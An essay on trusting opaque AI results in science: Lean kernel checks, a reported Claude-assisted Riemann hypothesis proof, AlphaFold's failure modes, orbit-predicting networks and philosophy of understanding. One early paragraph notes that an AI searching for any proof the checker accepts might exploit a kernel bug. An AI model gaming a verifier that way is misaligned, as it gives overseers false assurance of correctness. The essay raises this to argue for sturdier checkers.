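1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib.
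2. A person or an AI system writes the proof. It may contain shortcuts, such as an instruction to simplify an expression. A large program called the elaborator expands these into very small logical steps.
3. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks each of these steps against the rules of Lean's logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.
4. Other people can export the expanded proof and run it through kernels that different programmers have written in different languages.

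The kernel can be small because it only checks types. In Lean, a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves, much as 7 has the type "whole number". A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If the file applies this function to a proof of A, the kernel records the result as a proof of B, but if the file applies it to a proof of C, the types do not match and the kernel rejects the step. The check does not depend on what A and B are about or whether they are interesting.

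The elaborator is large and may well contain bugs, but these do little harm as long as the kernel checks the elaborator's output. A bug in the kernel would be serious. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs, but a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another that someone else wrote in a different language. The article also argues that using Lean to check an AI's work is not circular, because a language model produces text by statistical methods while a kernel applies fixed rules.

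Kernels that share an error can agree and still be wrong, just as different microscopes showed the same mesosome artifacts when every specimen had gone through the same fixative. All the kernels apply the same logic, so a contradiction in that logic would affect all of them. An AI that searches for anything the checker accepts might also find a bug that no honest mathematician would run into. People who rely on Lean to check AI proofs need kernels that can withstand such a search.

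### What people still have to judge

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one people had in mind. When Lean subtracts 3 from 2 in the counting numbers, for example, the answer is 0, because −1 is not a counting number and every calculation has to return something. A theorem that includes a subtraction may therefore mean something different from what its author intended, even if its proof is correct.

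In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof ran to hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean, and people checked it with kernels they had built themselves. *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Superinteressante's interview with de Moura, reports that mathematicians accepted the logic but were still arguing over whether the proof answered the original question.

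People also have to check that nobody has added an assumption. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" and carry on, or declare new axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. An author could prove a theorem in one line by declaring the theorem itself to be an axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so anyone who reads the list can easily catch this.

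On 12 November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Is the statement right? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Eight days later, mathematicians had to answer these questions about the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

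For numbers s greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number. Riemann suggested that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

The positions of the zeros determine how closely a formula predicts the number of primes. The formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, which is about 130 more than the actual 78,498. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at one million cannot be greater than about 550, and a similar limit holds for all larger numbers. Each limit is roughly the square root of the number multiplied by a much smaller factor.

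A mathematics student can understand this claim, and most number theorists already believed it. Many results also depended on it or on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is the same claim about a family of related functions. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller described a test for prime numbers that is always right if the generalised hypothesis is true. For a 100-digit number, it takes at most about 106,000 short calculations. Mathematicians have since found tests that do not need the hypothesis, but many other theorems still began with "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds".

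On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He said he had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions. He released the proof as Lean code, without a paper. The code came to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

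Alpöge built on an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov worked in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers, where a statement like Riemann's comes down to counting the solutions of an equation. He constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, as x³ has a triple zero at x = 0. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it has an m-fold zero at each of N solutions, N is at most D/m. A large m therefore gives a tight limit on the number of solutions.

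Mathematicians use calculus to recognise repeated zeros, because a repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. Whole numbers do not have derivatives, so Stepanov's method does not carry over to them directly. In the announcement, which thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length, Alpöge says he steered the work towards a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which is √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 links for the numbers up to one million. Alpöge expected this detail to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

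He was open about how little of the rest he had mastered, writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he said he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He had based his account of them on a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense" and referred anyone with doubts to the Lean code.

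### How others checked it

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that the proof was correct. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which coordinate the development of Lean and its library, endorsed the announcement. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints the full announcement, which answers Buzzard's questions one by one.

Alpöge took the statement of the theorem from Mathlib rather than writing it himself. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described the project to add the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to the library. The formal version says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to assign one. Experts in Lean and in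 number theory had examined this definition long before any proof depended on it.

Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. To check that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not just a similar one, community members put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with the code. They then ran the exported proof through several kernels. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is sound. This reduces the worry that all the kernels share a flaw in Lean's logic. Because the kernels checked the exported proof rather than the original files, malicious code in those files could not interfere.

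Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did his own checks. One kernel took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to accept the proof, and con-leche took a little over 3 minutes. Sutherland found that the proof depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. He also looked at whether it could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a useful test of the formal statement, since a subtly wrong version would probably not imply them. Xataka reports that he put the chance that something was amiss at "approximately zero".

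This gives the proof much better support than the four-colour theorem had in 1976, when mathematicians had to trust one large program written for a single purpose. The support is still of the kind Tymoczko described, because it consists of the results of running programs on computers. The proof is also much like Cole's certificate, because it took weeks to find but a kernel can check it in minutes, wherever it came from. However, people can check Alpöge's proof only with a machine, whereas Cole's audience could do the multiplication themselves.

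Claude's search was an opaque process, but nothing in the proof it produced is hidden. The trouble is its length.

### Too long or badly written

Reading all 17.4 million lines at ten seconds each would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Understanding the whole proof would take far longer than a career, because ten seconds is often too short to think a line through.

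Alpöge said in his note that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure. On 23 November he said it was a joke and apologised for the reaction it had caused, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He also acknowledged that the code contained a great deal of material that was unnecessary for the proof.

If every proof of a theorem has to be enormous, nobody will ever grasp one as a whole. But a long proof may instead be badly written and contain a short argument that people could follow once someone extracted it. The length of a first draft does not show which is the case.

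Volunteers began trying to shrink the proof almost at once. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, they found that only one of the files contained any comments and that the final argument took up about 6.6 percent of the proof. The rest built the tools for that argument, many of which came from well-established mathematics not yet in Mathlib. Deleting the unused parts would have shortened the code by only about 8 percent, and the volunteers could not get the trimmed version to compile.

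On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two rewritten versions, one of about 300,000 lines with explanatory notes and one of about 76,000 lines. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that cut across the original files, and then condensed the result. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and the notes. Both versions prove the same main theorems as the original, and the kernels accept them too.

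At ten seconds a line, someone could read the compact version in about 211 hours, or a little over five working weeks. The original was therefore badly written. But shorter code can be harder to understand. When Sernau's team published the new versions, they said that no mathematician had yet read the whole proof.

People who formalise proofs themselves usually have an explanation of the proof before they start. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project to formalise the prime number theorem, for which the mathematician Alex Kontorovich had prepared a "blueprint", a map of every statement in the proof and the other statements it depends on. Volunteers could take one statement from the map and prove it in a few spare hours. Alpöge's readers started with the finished code and had to make such a map themselves.

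By the end of November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, with help from several AI systems, had written a 265-page account of the proof that still left some intermediate results unproved. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he had also set out the main argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. Together, these constraints can leave only one possibility. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 2²⁰ and lies between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 must be zero, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Two other expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, follow the argument in detail, but AI systems wrote much of both, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full.

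MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note on 2 December that presents the logical core of the proof without the computational detail. If her account holds up, people can already follow the strategy, as they could with Appel and Haken's proof in 1976, though that is still far from following the proof itself. Nobody understood the proof in November, but that may soon change.

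### Why machine proofs are hard to read

In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results at once, including a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said a few weeks later that he had reduced its argument to half a page. People could clearly grasp the proof despite its length, but shortening it took someone who understood it well enough to see what could be cut.

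The article explains why machine proofs tend to need this work. A mathematician who spends months on a problem learns which approaches fail and why, and this affects how she writes the proof. She can tell her readers which steps are crucial and which are routine. Terence Tao calls this knowledge the proof's "penumbra". A proof without it can be correct in every line and still give readers no idea which steps to focus on.

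Someone who cannot follow Alpöge's argument can at least rely on the kernels that checked it. Readers have even less evidence that a proof is correct if nobody has formalised it.

### How mathematicians reacted

Few mathematicians doubted that Alpöge's proof was correct. James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99 percent before the checks were complete, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* His main reservation was about whether the formal statement correctly expressed the theorem, which the later comparison with Mathlib resolved.

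There was more disagreement about whether Alpöge should have released the proof when he did. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that he did not fully understand. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have prepared a readable account first, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports. Mathematicians normally expect an author to answer questions about a proof and defend any challenged step, which Alpöge could not do for large parts of his.

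That expectation protects readers from mistakes, though, and also gives them someone who can explain the argument. Lean protects against mistakes better than any author could, but it doesn't explain the argument, so Conrad and Granville have a stronger complaint about the missing explanation than about the risk of error. Alpöge could reply that releasing the code early let other people start working on the explanation, and that several of them did within two weeks.

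Maynard told reporters that he was "super excited" to see the problem solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Radziwiłł said that the question in mathematics is why things are true and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the proof and comparing the method to strip-mining. Tao has also said that the proof will take time to digest, and that there is at least a human author to consult.

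These judgements are about the proof as people first saw it. Maynard thought it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understood it. If Rubinstein's outline is accurate, the proof connects prime numbers with elliptic curves in a way nobody had expected. It would then contain an answer to Radziwiłł's question, but the first readers could not find that answer in 17 million lines.

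### A draft that people can read

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI. He was aiming at a larger family of functions than Alpöge's and used a completely different approach. He and Conrad, his former supervisor, had planned to spend another year on the draft. Conrad said they released it early because silence would have strengthened the impression that human creativity now requires AI.

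The draft is unfinished. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that on page 522 Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the argument that they had noticed with the help of AI models. He did not vouch for the strategy. Conrad called the proof credible and said it had no major gaps, while Masullo said it was not fit for submission.

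Readers can follow Masullo's reasoning and discuss it with him but do not know whether it works, whereas they know that Alpöge's proof works but cannot follow it. Mathematicians might still learn something from Masullo's draft if its strategy failed, because they could see where and why it broke down. When a Lean file fails to compile, Lean reports the line where the check stopped, which is much less informative.

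The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. It now has to decide how its rules apply, and has not decided whether Alpöge will get the prize. The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called Alpöge's announcement historic but said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". By early December the institute had moved the problem from its "Unsolved" list to one headed "Active", according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, although that summary credits the proof to the wrong mathematician. General acceptance used to mean that specialists had read a proof and found no errors, but many mathematicians already accept this one without having read it.

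## Scientific predictions that work without an explanation

Opaque tools are harder to test in empirical science than in mathematics. A Lean kernel could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in less than half an hour, but no program can check that a protein has the shape a model predicts. Someone has to measure the protein, which may take months or years, and the result covers only what they measured, whereas a checked proof covers every case of its theorem. Scientists also have little use for a prediction once they have measured the answer, so the predictions they most want are usually ones that nobody has tested.

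### From a sequence to a shape

The best-known example is predicting protein structure. A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene quickly and cheaply, but they long depended on slow experiments to find the shape. In X-ray crystallography, for example, researchers grow crystals of the protein and work out where its atoms are from how the crystals scatter X-rays.

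AlphaFold, a series of AI systems from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold 2, which appeared in 2020, works in four steps:

1. The user enters the protein's sequence of amino acids.
2. The program searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up.
3. A neural network looks for positions that tend to change together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bigger may survive only alongside a mutation that makes the other smaller. Linked changes are therefore a clue that two positions are close.
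4. The network combines these clues with patterns from the roughly 170,000 measured structures in its training data, and gives coordinates for the protein's atoms.

*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) credits the big gains since the first AlphaFold to new network designs with attention modules, which relate each position in the protein chain to the others. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

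Nobody can follow how AlphaFold, DeepMind's neural network, arrives at the coordinates of a protein's atoms, but software can draw them as a picture that any biologist can read. DeepMind and its partners have published more than 200 million predicted structures, while biologists have measured only about a quarter of a million, so for most proteins the prediction is the only structure available.

### Accuracy and confidence

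Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP collect protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and ask teams to predict them. The organisers score each prediction by laying it over the measured structure as closely as possible and finding the percentage of positions within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured places (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. If they are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 89.5.

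AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4. Its error along the protein's backbone was typically about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's was 2.8 ångströms. Predicting how a protein holds a small molecule is harder. In DeepMind's own test on 428 pairs of proteins and small molecules, AlphaFold 3 put the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position about 76 percent of the time.

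AlphaFold estimates how accurate its prediction is at each position in a protein, on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepMind advises users to treat scores above 90 as very reliable, scores from 70 to 90 as good predictions of the backbone, and scores below 50 as too unreliable to show the shape. In DeepMind's 2021 predictions for human proteins, 36 percent of positions scored above 90 and another 22 percent scored between 70 and 90. A low score often marks a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape.

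A separate estimate covers the distance between parts. Two rigid sections joined by a flexible link may each score 95 even though their arrangement is a guess. A biologist who looked only at those scores might design an experiment around a nonexistent gap between the sections.

### Mistakes behind high scores

AlphaFold 2's confidence scores are also predictions, and they can be wrong. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its structures directly with X-ray data. Most of the parts with high confidence scores fitted the data well, but about 10 percent of those with the highest scores had errors large enough to mislead someone designing a drug. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses.

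Some proteins switch between two stable shapes. In 2022 Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 of them, and 94 percent of its predictions matched one shape but not the other. AlphaFold nevertheless assigned moderate or high confidence to about three-quarters of the positions that move in the switch. A user who saw only the prediction would have no hint that a second shape existed.

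AlphaFold also does badly with altered proteins. A single mutation can stop a protein from folding, but the guidance for DeepMind's database warns that AlphaFold will probably still predict a folded shape. Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) tested a more drastic change on CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that fuels most work in cells. On the computer, they replaced all the amino acids that hold the ATP, so it should no longer have bound. AlphaFold 3 and several similar systems still mostly put it in the same place, even when bulky amino acids filled the binding pocket.

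These failures matter because someone who understands why ATP binds to CDK2 can say what would happen without the contacts that hold it in place. AlphaFold's accuracy on natural proteins does not extend to proteins altered in this way.

### The folding problem that remains

In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, it would need more than 10²⁷ years to try them all. Real proteins often fold in less than a second, so they must follow a much shorter route.

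AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but does not show how the protein folds into it. Carlos Outeiral and colleagues (2022) tested whether the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs produce before their final prediction resemble the stages of real folding. The programs were worse at predicting how a protein folds than a trivial rule based on facts such as the protein's length.

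AlphaFold may still contain some of the physics that determines a protein's shape, though nobody has yet extracted that part of the explanation. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold 2 a mixture of good and bad candidate shapes for a protein, without any related sequences. Its confidence was a good guide to which candidates were closest to the protein's true shape. They concluded that the network had learned something like an energy function, a measure of how stable each shape is, and needed related sequences mainly to find a starting point for its search.

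Biologists do gain understanding with AlphaFold's help. They can use a predicted structure to work out why an enzyme accepts one molecule but not another. The explanation then comes from the biologist, though it depends on the structure AlphaFold predicted.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

It is hard to tell whether AlphaFold has found the principles of folding, because nobody can write them down for comparison. Planetary orbits make a cleaner test. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. His law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses do not. For example, if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would barely escape.

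Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has made the step from Kepler to Newton. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict each position from the earlier ones. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. For each coordinate, it chose among 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, rather than giving an exact value.

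The network's predictions were very accurate on solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had stayed still.

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network new tasks that are easy with Newton's laws. They made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, and retrained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones, which would be unlikely if the network had organised what it learned around those quantities.

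The researchers also retrained the network to predict the force on a planet. For each of five samples of solar systems, they then used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that averages the answers for the two most similar known cases. The formula search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times. The control shows that a system could pass the test by using the right quantities, which the transformer evidently did not do. It does not show what an understanding of gravity looks like inside a machine, because the simple method contains no law of gravity either.

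A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the transformer may have been unable to work out part of the answer. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true forces from every test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to find. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements do reveal both masses, but the search again returned a wrong formula.

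### Kepler's model and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to specific causes, one of which was the use of bins. At the start of training, a network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and Liu and colleagues found that the original network had only partly learned this. A network with such a poor map of space cannot calculate distances well, let alone forces. The researchers therefore trained new networks on exact coordinates. They also added small random errors to the training data so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes.

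These networks predicted orbits well, and what they represented internally depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 earlier positions, the dimensions of the planet's ellipse could be read almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, but the force on the planet could not. With only the last two positions, the reverse was true.

The arithmetic of motion suggests why. Over a short interval, a planet's next position is roughly twice its current position, minus its previous one, plus a term proportional to the force. A network given two positions has everything except the force, so it has to calculate something equivalent to it. Two positions were enough to determine the force only because every sun in these simulations had the same mass.

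The networks with the longer memory also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to small errors than calculating a force from two. Anyone choosing a network by accuracy would therefore have picked Kepler's model over Newton's. Liu and colleagues could produce Newton's only because they knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their network does not output an equation.

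Neither experiment settles what larger models can do. Vafa and colleagues tested three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, but was not told that these numbers were forces. Most of their estimates for the other moments were poor. The models failed to recognise where Newton's law applied, although all three could have recited it. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since. A model that wrote down the law and used it to answer new questions would also give people something to check, unlike a bare list of positions.

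### Evidence that a model matches the world

People can learn from some models while ignoring how they run. Around 1970 the economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregation with coins on a board. Each coin stood for a household that moved if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board soon split into separate neighbourhoods, even when every household was willing to be in a minority. It matters a great deal whether real households move because too few of their neighbours are like them, but not whether someone runs the model with coins or a computer program, or how the programmer wrote the code.

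The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2019), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, applies this reasoning to neural networks. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding something through a network is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the network to the thing it is about, rather than opacity. Dermatologists have good evidence that a mole's colour and outline are related to whether it is cancerous, so a network that sorts photographs of moles can add to their understanding. The network that sorted faces into criminals and non-criminals had no such evidence behind it, and tracing its every calculation would not have provided any.

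Until scientists have that evidence, a network offers only a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something might come about. Jensen (2025) uses the term in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* to summarise Sullivan's view. Schelling at least began with a hypothesis about households. Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* points out that machine learning models begin with data, so both the hypothesis and the evidence for it have to come later.

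Critics reply that Sullivan is right only about a weak kind of understanding. They argue that people who want to explain why something happens, not just describe it better, also have to understand the model.

AlphaFold seems to support the critics. Thousands of measurements connect its predicted shapes to real ones, yet it does not enable anyone to explain why proteins fold as they do. Sullivan could fairly answer that those measurements support a link to the finished shape, not to the process of folding, so much link uncertainty remains. But that answer makes opacity more important than her thesis suggests, because researchers must learn what the network relies on before they can tell whether anything in it corresponds to folding.

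Sullivan accepts some of this. In later work she says that people need to know about the high-level features a model uses, though not the details of its calculations. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that when mistakes would have serious consequences, people need both stronger evidence for the link and more transparency. Her position is most convincing where scientists already know which features matter, as with moles, and less helpful when a network has found a pattern nobody expected.

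### Ideas that someone else tests

Opacity matters much less if nobody relies on the prediction itself. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) draws on an old distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Other chemists accepted the ring because of experiments, so it did not matter whether daydreams are reliable. Duede argues that a neural network can likewise suggest an idea that scientists then justify by other means.

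In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues searched for antibiotics by training a network on 2,335 molecules to predict which ones stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They used it to rank about 6,000 known compounds and tested 99 of the most promising in the laboratory. Of these, 51 worked, and one, which they named halicin, cured infections in mice. Nearly half of the network's suggestions were wrong, but they did no harm because laboratory testing ruled them out.

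The tests could not catch the opposite mistake, in which the network gave a good antibiotic a low rank and so nobody tested it. Any such mistakes make the search less efficient but don't make its results less trustworthy.

Duede's argument covers only cases where someone carries out the test. A biologist who takes a structure from AlphaFold's database and tests it experimentally is using the prediction as a suggestion, but one who uses it to interpret other results without testing it is treating it as a fact. Most of the 200 million structures will never be tested, so biologists who rely on them need some other reason to think AlphaFold is right.

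### Black holes and independent methods

Astronomers cannot travel to a black hole to check a picture of it, so they need the independent checks that Doboszewski and Elder ask for. Doboszewski and Elder add that the training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and that astronomers should track any bias their choices introduce. Astronomers should also first try the method on something they have already explored by other means.

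A search for asteroids in the Hubble telescope's archive meets these conditions easily. More than 11,000 volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails in old images, and researchers trained a network on the results. The network then picked out 2,487 more possible trails. The researchers could tell a trail from a false alarm by eye, so they were able to confirm 1,701 of these without knowing how the network had chosen them.

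The Event Horizon Telescope's astronomers rely on agreement between methods, much as Hacking's microscopists did. They reconstruct each image with several algorithms, and they trust the ring because nearly all the reconstructions show it. Bright spots on the ring move when the astronomers change the method or its settings, so they dismiss the spots as artefacts.

PRIMO, a machine learning method, produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was about twice as sharp as the original. It analyzed 30,720 simulated images to learn which fine details usually accompany which coarse ones, then used the coarse details in the telescope's data to fill in the fine ones. PRIMO is not a neural network, and Doboszewski and Elder do not consider its algorithm especially opaque. They still think astronomers should not rely on the extra detail, because it comes from the simulations and no independent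 method can yet check it. PRIMO's developers also published a version blurred to the telescope's real resolution.

Known physics cannot always make up for an opaque method. For the black hole in M87, a clear group of simulations reproduces what astronomers observe. For the one at the centre of the Milky Way, astronomers compared the simulations with 11 facts drawn from observations. Six simulations matched all 11 at first, but each failed at least one when the astronomers ran them for longer. They cannot tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the calculation is not precise enough, so a method trained on these simulations would inherit a fault that nobody can locate.

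### The precedent of metformin

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors in France began prescribing metformin for diabetes in 1957. It lowers blood sugar, largely by reducing the amount that the liver releases. Researchers did not find until around 2000 that it interferes with mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and they still disagree about how much this matters at ordinary doses.

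By then a large British trial had reported that overweight patients who took metformin were about a third less likely to die during the study than those on conventional treatment, which was mainly diet. Doctors had good reason to believe that metformin worked, and they didn't need to understand the mechanism to know that it did.

The precedent of metformin supports some uses of AI better than others. Every metformin tablet contains the same molecule, so a trial in one group of patients is evidence of how the drug will work in another. AlphaFold's predictions cover 200 million different proteins, and a correct prediction for one protein is much weaker evidence that the prediction for another is correct.

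Researchers can test a single AI system that does the same job repeatedly in the way they test a drug. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, they randomly assigned each woman's breast scan either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a reading with the help of AI. Radiologists using AI detected 29 percent more cancers. This result is evidence about the system's effect in clinics like those in the trial, whether or not anyone can explain how it picks out tumours.

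Because nobody knew how metformin worked, regulators also could not tell from theory whether it was as risky as phenformin, a close chemical relative. Phenformin caused a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in some patients, and the United States took it off general sale in the late 1970s. US regulators approved metformin only in 1994, after decades of use elsewhere had shown that the problem was much rarer with metformin. Hospitals face a similar difficulty when a company updates an AI system that has done well in a trial. If nobody knows why the old version worked, only another test can show whether the new one does.

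## What is lost when a result is used but not understood

A hospital that does not know why its scan-reading system works has to test every new version. Suppose it could consult an oracle, a device that answers every empirical question correctly but explains nothing. The hospital could ask whether the new version was safe and skip the trial. Since the oracle is never wrong, anything its users still lack must come from not understanding its answers.

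### A perfect oracle

In *The Theory of Everything*, a chapter of his book *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch imagines that a visitor from another planet leaves an oracle on earth that predicts the result of any experiment people describe to it. He is arguing against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only a tool for making predictions. He quotes Steven Weinberg, who wrote that "it simply doesn't matter" whether physicists explain the motion of planets by gravitational fields or by curved space-time, as long as the predictions are right. If that were true, people who had the oracle would need theories only for entertainment.

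Deutsch imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but gives no explanations. He thinks people who had it would need theories as much as ever. Engineers could describe a spaceship to the oracle and learn that it would explode on take-off, but not how to prevent the explosion. To improve the design, they would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work. The oracle would therefore replace experiments but not theorising. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives the result of any experiment that someone carries out, without an explanation.

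Deutsch's practical argument that the engineers need a theory gets weaker as the oracle answers more kinds of question. If the design involves 50 yes-or-no choices, there are about 10¹⁵ possible ships, and an oracle that only judged individual designs, at a million a second, would take about 36 years to check them all. Someone who knew why ships explode could rule out most of them in advance. But if the oracle answers every empirical question, the engineers can ask which of the designs would fly. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) starts from an oracle more like this one, which supplies a vaccine against a new virus or a checkable proof of an old conjecture.

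People could also use either oracle to gain understanding. A patient engineer could ask empirical questions, such as what would happen if the fuel valve were wider, and with enough answers work out why the ship explodes. Scientists with such an oracle would have all the evidence they could want, and would lack understanding only until someone connected the answers. It is harder to say what people would lose if they never did that work.

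### Intelligible theories

De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, count understanding nature among the aims of science. In their view, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations.

Someone who thinks of a gas as tiny particles in rapid motion can see that heating a sealed tin of it will make the particles hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise and the tin may burst. She needs no equation for this, and she can say at once what would happen if the tin were in a freezer. Someone who had only the oracle would have to ask about each case.

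In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) adopt this account because it lets them judge understanding by what scientists can do with an idea. They conclude that AlphaFold is an oracle, which does not directly give biologists new understanding but might help them reach it.

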